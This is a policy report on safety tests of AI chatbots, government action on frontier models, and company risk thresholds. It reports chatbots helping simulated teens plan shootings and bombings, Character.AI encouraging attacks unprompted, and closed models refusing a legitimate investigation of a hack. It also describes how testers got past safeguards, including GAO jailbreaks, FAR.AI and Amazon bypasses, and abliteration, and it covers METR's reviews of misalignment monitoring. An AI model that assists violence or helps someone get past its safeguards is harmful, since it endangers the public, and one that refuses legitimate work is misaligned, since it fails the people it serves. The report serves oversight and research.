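In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and CNN tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. According to Gizmodo, in each conversation the testers first sent two messages suggesting that the user was thinking about violence, then two asking for help with it. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings of synagogues, so the overall figures combine terrorism with other violence.

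Eight of the ten chatbots helped plan violent attacks in more than half of their responses, according to Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026). Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the ten chatbots assisted in about 75% of responses on average, with Perplexity and Meta AI at or close to 100%. The chatbots discouraged violence in 12% of responses overall. Claude did so in 76% of its responses, and the other nine averaged about 5% if every chatbot gave the same number of responses.

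Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Gizmodo points out that My AI is built on ChatGPT, which was among the eight chatbots that usually helped. My AI and ChatGPT therefore probably differed because of their instructions and filters, not their underlying models' capabilities. This supports CCDH chief executive Imran Ahmed's argument that companies can already prevent this harm.

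The test mainly measured help with planning attacks, but it also recorded cases where a chatbot encouraged them without being asked. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, did so in seven cases. The companies' responses are self-reported. Meta said it took immediate steps to fix the problem. Google said the testers had used an older model, and that its own review found the current one responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts.

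The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran the other undercover test at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, is dated 16 October 2026, and the GAO released it on 18 November. The investigators used the consumer versions of Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash in spring 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*.

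MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO investigators tested whether four chatbots would help plan an attack. They randomly assigned two to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They then did further research and consulted experts, and the GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

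IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports flaws in the plans. One proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, and other responses included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The GAO assessed whether the information could assist planning, which is a less demanding test than whether an attack would succeed.

Four successes in four attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often such attempts succeed. If each attempt had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with safeguards that stop about half of such attempts, as well as with safeguards that stop none. The GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare companies. A small sample still doesn't give a company grounds to dismiss a documented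 failure.

Some safeguards took effect late. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Such measures may help the police or prevent a second attempt, but they do little about information the user has already copied.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The GAO's report withholds the prompts and doesn't identify which chatbot produced which plan. That makes the test harder to copy, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check a fix. It also means no company has to explain why it did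 worse than its rivals.

The GAO made no recommendations either. Kevin Walsh, who directs its technology audits, explained that its recommendations usually go to government agencies, while this report reviewed private products, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Leicht proposed that somebody attach a recommendation to every set of results, and Hassan has partly taken on that role here. She will chair the Senate homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on AI safety, and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing. These are still plans rather than policy changes, and because she requested the investigation, its result probably strengthened a case she already meant to make.

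### Whether the tested model was too old

Companies often reply that the testers used an outdated model. Google said so about both undercover tests. OpenAI told ABC News that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT months earlier, according to *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (Tom's Guide).

This is usually true, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to use the current product. But publication takes so long that companies can almost always give this reply. The CCDH and CNN published in March 2026, about three months after they finished testing, and the GAO took at least five months. People who used the older models in the meantime had only the protection those models gave. Newer models also aren't reliably safer, as Gemini 3 Pro's APE results showed.

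In March 2026, shortly before or during the GAO's test, Google said its current model handled the CCDH's prompts well. That spring, the GAO obtained attack-planning information from Gemini. Google's statement could still be accurate, because the CCDH asked direct questions, and a model may refuse those but answer an investigator who spends hours trying to get past its safeguards. Google may therefore have fixed the fault the CCDH reported without stopping more determined users from getting such information.

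OpenAI offered better evidence than the other companies. It reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the GAO's test, then gave the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that the newer model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that only three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and GPT-6 Astra refused those three requests.

Three failures in 325 is less than 1%, yet the GAO concluded that ChatGPT had provided information that someone could use in an attack. An average over all responses is a poor measure when an attacker can keep asking and needs only a few answers. OpenAI also conducted the replay itself, and the GAO's report includes no independent verification of it. In addition, the investigators wrote their requests in response to what the older ChatGPT told them, whereas a person facing the newer model would try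 something else after each refusal. The replay is useful evidence that OpenAI's newer model resists an old set of requests, but only a new undercover test could show how it responds to someone who adapts.

Testers could weaken the objection by repeating their tests on current models just before publication. Hadley puts the cost of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark at $500. The GAO's test would cost far more to repeat because it needed investigators and outside experts. But even a small independent rerun would be better evidence than a company's statement that its product has improved.

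### Whether the information was already on the web

Google also said that any actionable information in Gemini's answers to the CCDH's prompts was available in a library or on the open web. Anthropic made a more careful version of this argument about the GAO's test, saying that the investigators had not measured uplift because they had not measured what a person could achieve without a chatbot.

Anthropic's criticism is sound. The GAO agreed that a comparison with a control group would have value, but replied that it had not set out to measure how much time a chatbot saves. Walsh has nevertheless warned that AI lets people do harm faster, and Cybernews reports that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months. These claims may well be right, but the test can't confirm them because it had no group working without chatbots.

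Tech Against Terrorism's pilot did have a baseline, which was a set of automated web searches. Hadley reports that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and that nine of them gave accurate, usable content. This is stronger evidence against the search-engine objection than either undercover test provides, but the benchmark overstates uplift if the automated search is less thorough than a motivated person. An uplift study with real participants would be more convincing.

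Hadley also thinks the objection is wrong about how a chatbot helps, because it relies on the idea that one decisive piece of information makes a person able to carry out an attack. For someone radicalising alone, he argues, small contributions add up over a long conversation. The model may correct a mistake, ease a hesitation or treat the project as serious, none of which a search engine does. The argument is plausible, but his benchmark uses single questions, so it doesn't measure this effect. Elevate's long conversations come closer, but because the users are simulated, they can show only how a chatbot behaves, not how it affects a person.

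OpenAI's own rules don't allow it to rely on the objection that the information is already available elsewhere. Its published specification for model behaviour, which it cited in its reply to the GAO, requires models to refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another setting. A model that helps a user who has just expressed an interest in violence breaks that rule even if the answer is in a library, though availability affects how much harm the answer could do. The objection is weaker still for terrorism promotion, because a recruitment appeal adapted to one listener can work without any new information, however much propaganda already exists.

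### Efficiency or transformation

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that generative AI does more to make terrorists efficient than to transform what they do. They said many of the feared uses come from worst-case reasoning and have seldom occurred. In their account, terrorists have historically preferred tools that are accessible, cheap, and easy to use and adapt.

Hadley agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists choose tools by these criteria, they have good reason to choose an open-weight model without safeguards, running on a private computer. Such a model meets each of the criteria. It also requires no account and keeps no record that a company could inspect, and no provider can cut off access to it.

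His answer deals with whether terrorists will adopt the technology, but they could adopt a cheap, convenient tool that adds little to what they can already do. The October report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it examined, apart from one extremist chatbot. LBC reports that a self-described Nazi had removed an AI model's safeguards and was selling access to the modified model. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 attacks and plots in which an AI tool gave practical help, so the sceptics can't call such use merely hypothetical.

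Efficiency alone could matter if it lets more people move from intending an attack to attempting one, but this is hard to measure. Hadley and the sceptics disagree about the size of the harm in the earlier calculation. No test of whether models refuse requests can settle that disagreement.

### Whether the tester supplied the dangerous part

OpenAI also complained that the GAO's report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and the agency's own analysis. MeriTalk reports that the investigators did assemble the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. In reply, the GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information an attacker could use.

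OpenAI has a point about how to read "viable". The experts judged completed plans, and professional investigators may recognize useful answers and fill gaps that would stop a beginner. The RAND study described earlier suggests that expertise can matter more than access to a model. Results from skilled investigators are therefore a better guide to what skilled attackers could get from a model than to what beginners could.

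The GAO could settle much of this by having outside experts review the conversations in confidence, mark where each part of each plan came from, and judge whether the chatbots' contributions would have been useful on their own. The GAO has good reason to keep the plans secret, and this review would not require publishing them.

The complaint is weaker against the CCDH's test, because its testers expressed violent intent before asking for practical help, which should have made the model more careful. A chatbot that refused the later requests would have passed, and Claude usually refused them. Tech Against Terrorism's testers also had little room to add anything, since each grade depended on one answer to one question.

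### Open-weight models after release

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can only respond to a bad test result by improving the next version. Even a good result gives little protection, because users can remove the model's safeguards (known as abliteration). In Tech Against Terrorism's October edition, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100, while a copy with its safeguards removed scored about 3.

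Copies of AI models stripped of their safeguards have become common and appear quickly. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models labelled as abliterated on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Using a wider definition, Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. In 2024, a stripped copy of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear. The average is now under three days, so some users will already have a copy without the tested safeguards by the time an outside group publishes its results. The developer also can't see how people use those copies. Ash accepts that stripped models are moving too quickly for Elevate to fix this problem.

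A test before release can still change what a developer does. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try removing their own safeguards and to give accredited users early access to new models for independent testing. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. He knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test.

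The organisation also wants public repositories to ban stripped models, which would at least make new copies harder to find. Hugging Face objects that a model without refusals isn't necessarily harmful, since refusals also block helpful uses. It cites the time OpenAI's agents hacked its servers, when it turned to Chinese open-weight models to investigate because advanced closed models had mistaken the investigation for an attack and refused to help.

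Companies may have only days to act on a test's findings before they publish a model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and had announced that it would publish the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop software exploits. The finding concerned cyberattacks, not terrorism. Four days later Moonshot published the weights on schedule, after which it could no longer change every copy of the model.

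## Releases restricted or withdrawn over dangerous capabilities

Moonshot published Kimi K3 on schedule despite the warning from government testers. In several other cases since 2025, a company has added safeguards to a new model or limited who could use it because tests showed a danger or could not rule one out. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two models.

### Biological safeguards in 2025

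When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters that check for dangerous requests during a conversation. Before the release, it had run a small uplift trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, participants who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the capability threshold that called for these safeguards, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

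OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. It rated the product "High" in biology, the rating it gives models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and added the matching safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

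The test results affected the terms of release but did not stop either product from going on sale. By their own accounts, both companies would have released the products without the extra safeguards if they had waited for proof of danger. But both had been preparing these safeguards for months because they expected to need them soon, so the tests probably affected when the safeguards were introduced more than whether they were.

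The safeguards had drawbacks for Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply to a critic from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei says Anthropic adopted strong biological safeguards after "concerning results" in uplift trials and has since seen and blocked possible attempts at weapons misuse. Like Karnofsky, he acknowledges that the filters block harmless requests. He writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

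Amodei's description of the trials is more alarming than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Both could be right, since a worrying result can be inconclusive, but Amodei was also defending the company's record.

### A bypass found before GPT-5's release

FAR.AI got past all of GPT-5's real-time protections against weapons misuse, and OpenAI fixed the weakness before releasing the model in August 2025. The protections were already stronger than those of o3, an earlier model, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

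FAR.AI's claim to have caused this fix is more convincing than its claim about persuasion, because OpenAI repaired the specific weakness FAR.AI had reported. Another tester might have found it in time, but here there is no industry-wide trend that could explain the change instead. The newsletter doesn't say whether the repair delayed the launch or how the repaired safeguards did in a retest. FAR.AI was still talking to OpenAI about strengthening them, so it evidently thought they needed more work. FAR.AI also found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its new biological protections.

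FAR.AI had less success with another weakness, which lets people remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. It discovered the problem in 2024, but the following year GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 still scored close to 100% for harmfulness after such an attack. FAR.AI says many of the problems it finds have no technical solution yet. OpenAI may therefore have responded quickly on GPT-5 as much because the fault was easy to repair as because the company took it seriously.

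### The restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in software, including code that human experts had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model found thousands of such flaws across major operating systems and web browsers.

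Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies whose systems control critical infrastructure, then to about 40 more software companies. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix their software before attackers got similar tools. By 2 June Anthropic was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

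This evidence is harder to dispute than the results of a biological test, because a software company can check whether a reported flaw exists, while an uplift trial measures the danger only by proxy. Delay also gave companies time to fix the flaws. Holding back a model that might help someone make a biological weapon gives the public no comparable way to prepare.

Amodei says Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't offer one to everyone until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

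The restriction also benefited Anthropic commercially. As Leicht points out, a warning about danger advertises a model's power, and the first partners included Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic had good reason to please. The blogger thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei lists were costly, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Still, Anthropic probably restricted the model mainly because of the capability results. Companies normally sell a new leading model as soon as they can, and Anthropic offered this class of model to the public once it had safeguards it considered adequate. OpenAI also limited a model built for cybersecurity to vetted partners, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, so this kind of restriction was not unique to Anthropic's marketing.

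### The executive order of 2 June

Mythos also influenced government policy. President Trump had taken a largely hands-off approach to AI, but on 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order on advanced models and cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware calls the order a clear response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models, and Mondaq says that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber effectively reshaped the administration's approach. These are outside interpretations, but the order supports them because it deals almost entirely with hacking.

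According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can volunteer a model for assessment. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

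The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A participating developer can therefore release its model after the 30 days even if the tests go badly.

Concern about holding back the industry also shaped the order. Trump had declined to sign a very similar version less than two weeks earlier, and Davis Wright Tremaine says the only substantive change was that the access period was shortened from 90 days to 30. An early draft would have made the process compulsory. Mythos may explain why the administration acted, but it doesn't explain why theer scheme is voluntary or why the access period is 30 days.

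### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

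Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable 5 itself, and its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards. The table draws on Anthropic's statements, reporting by Herrera and Nolan, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials and the Treasury secretary about the bypass |
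| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Customers lose access to the models |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

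The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive was the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

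### The evidence behind the directive

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's security concern, and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. After the controls ended, Anthropic confirmed that the government had acted after learning of Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

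The government's most direct public account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also said no other departments had formally reviewed the decision, because this kind of letter doesn't require it. S&P Global's article includes no specific results from the government's evaluation.

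An official who spoke anonymously told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department had acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, and after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic would need to repair a faulty safeguard, but unprepared government systems would justify a delay even if the safeguards worked.

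Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other models could find them too. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code. By this account, the bypass gave an attacker no more help than products already on sale.

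Katie Moussouris, a security expert, agreed after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but Amazon or the government could have contradicted her description of it by publishing the details.

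Showing that the output was harmless doesn't fully address the government's concern, because officials also worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, and even a harmless bypass shows that they can fail. Anthropic replies that its filters have a safety margin: they block many requests that are probably innocent, so a small bypass gives access only to those requests, while the dangerous ones remain blocked. On this view, Amazon's bypass reached only requests within the margin. The disagreement depends on whether someone who can get that far could reach the dangerous requests with more effort. Thousands of hours of testing have found no universal jailbreak, which supports Anthropic's position, although the company expects that somebody will eventually find one.

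The company also objected to the process, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent and fair law based on technical facts. It argued that withdrawing a product over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Herrera and Nolan report that many security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so no company could meet a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass.

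### What changed in the safeguards

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

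The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. If Anthropic is right that the original bypass exposed nothing dangerous, the change made the product worse for customers with little gain in safety. The change still counts as an impact, and it probably benefited Anthropic mainly by helping to get the models back on sale.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It offered staff and computing power for the testing and promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

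Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four proposed criteria: how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two. If the government and the company had agreed on such a scale before June, they would have had less to argue about on June 12. But they could still have disagreed about the scores, and the draft doesn't set a score that would justify withdrawing a product.

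### What Amazon's report decided

Amazon's report probably determined when the government acted. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the release of Fable 5 and that the government had not objected. The government imposed the controls three days after the release and one day after Jassy's calls. But at least five other companies also called officials to warn them.

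But the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and later said it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off one such company when the government asked, according to a source close to it, but the episode had damaged trust.

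The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing its product as a weapon in every press release.

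The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic says that model could find the same flaws. This difference in treatment is hard to justify if the government acted because of the flaws in Amazon's report. Singling out Anthropic makes sense if the reason was its model's underlying ability. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Under this second explanation, the bypass mattered mainly as a sign that the safeguards might not contain that ability.

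The end of the controls doesn't answer the question either. The government lifted them after Anthropic had built the new filter and promised closer cooperation, but this was also about when the official had expected the government's own systems to be ready. Anthropic had strong reasons to reach an agreement, whatever it thought of the evidence. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that continued hostility could have obstructed this.

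Amazon's test was therefore probably necessary for the withdrawal on 12 June, but not sufficient. The same report about a less powerful model, or one from a company on better terms with the administration, might well have led the company only to fix the problem privately. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass in the usual way. If Jassy hadn't already had a call with the White House scheduled for that Thursday, the matter might have ended there.

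### Testing before release since June

The executive order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. That month, an official said the framework for voluntary testing was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

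In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement because the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for errors. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that the standards agency NIST publish the criteria for partners.

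Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help hackers, but it makes the tests' effect very hard to judge. If a company delays a model after a bad classified result, the public may see only a later launch date. Because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet it, as Ropes & Gray points out. A secret threshold also can't serve as a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

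The Fable case also made the order less voluntary in practice than it is on paper. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". The threat might not hold up in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground" because export laws were not designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by negotiating, so it did not need a court ruling.

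### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Amazon could phone the Treasury secretary, but most outside testers have only their published findings and whatever influence the company gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes work at METR, the testing organisation whose head had earlier complained about confidentiality agreements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), they assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims the developer did not intend.

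Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

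A review like this gives a company little reason to withdraw a model, since the reviewers accept that the model is safe enough for now. It does give the company a reason to improve its methods before building a more capable one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after the company's comments.

No change to a model or a release appears to have followed the October criticism by early December, only about six weeks later. METR got much more access for its next assessment, but the criticism can't have caused this. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data for an assessment published on 5 November, so the work must have begun in August.

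Earlier reviews suggest that criticism can at least change what Anthropic writes. METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, first in a version dated 11 February and then in a revised version it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and later updated that review. A more accurate risk report is useful to readers but isn't an impact by itself.

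The November work is more directly relevant to a company decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had updated the company's threshold for AI that automates AI research. Rodriguez explains that a model reaches the threshold when it speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and its internal development easier to monitor. Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If they had, the extra protections were due sooner than Anthropic thought.

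Outsiders can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, giving as its reason the need to protect confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so readers can see its warning, but they don't have the evidence to test it.

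### Terrorism promotion

None of these decisions concerned terrorism promotion. A company or government may have held back a release for that reason elsewhere, but the best-documented cases concern biological weapons and hacking. The biological safeguards block help with planning and carrying out a biological terrorist attack, but they don't address recruitment appeals.

FAR.AI's two pieces of work in 2025 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI fixed the weapons weakness before releasing GPT-5, but the persuasion results led at most to improvements in later models. This doesn't show that OpenAI cared less about incitement, because FAR.AI tested GPT-5 before its launch, when a repair was easiest, while the persuasion results concerned models already on sale.

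Withholding a model would also do less to prevent terrorism promotion than to prevent hacking. Mythos had abilities that other models lacked, so withholding it from the public kept them from most attackers. But any current chatbot can write propaganda, and a propagandist refused by one model can use an older or open-weight one. A company can usually do more to prevent this harm by improving refusals than by delaying a launch. The executive order's classified tests wouldn't identify the problem, because they measure only cyber ability.

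## What company rules and the law require after a bad result

When OpenAI and Anthropic added biological safeguards in 2025, each followed a written policy that set out in advance what the company would have to do if a model reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no such policy for terrorism promotion. Laws on advanced AI models mostly concern other dangers, and laws on terrorist content mostly apply once somebody has published it. A company that gets a bad result on terrorism promotion may therefore have no written duty to act.

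### Which harms have thresholds

By late 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the severe risks of their most advanced models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of these policies contain capability thresholds. The most common subjects are biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. The table compares three leading developers. "Studied" means the company researches the risk but has set no threshold for it.

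| Harm domain | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Studied | None | Threshold |
| Hacking | Threshold | None | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misalignment | Studied | Threshold | Threshold |
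| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | None | Threshold |
| Terrorism as such | None | None | None |

Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, compared the three companies' policies in August 2026 and found that none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk. OpenAI's policy mentions terror only as something that biological or chemical weapons could make more frequent. A model that helped someone plan a shooting would cross none of these thresholds. A model that wrote recruitment appeals would cross one only if it was good enough at changing people's minds to reach Google's threshold for manipulation.

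Companies have mostly named less catastrophic harms in policies that don't promise to stop a launch after a particular result. Two of the other companies name such harms. Cohere's policy covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's covers persuasion and large-scale discrimination. METR lists neither company among those with capability thresholds or with conditions for halting a release. None of the twelve policies lists factual error as a main risk.

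### What crossing a threshold requires

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical", the higher of the two levels, also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, for its hacking ability, in *Path to Astra*. It had already paused some training and research in August while it assessed the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also said that month that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest levels.

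Even when a company has set a threshold, the outcome depends on more than the test score. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance and gives the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff. The group weighs the results with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and can ask for deeper research before it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It then recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

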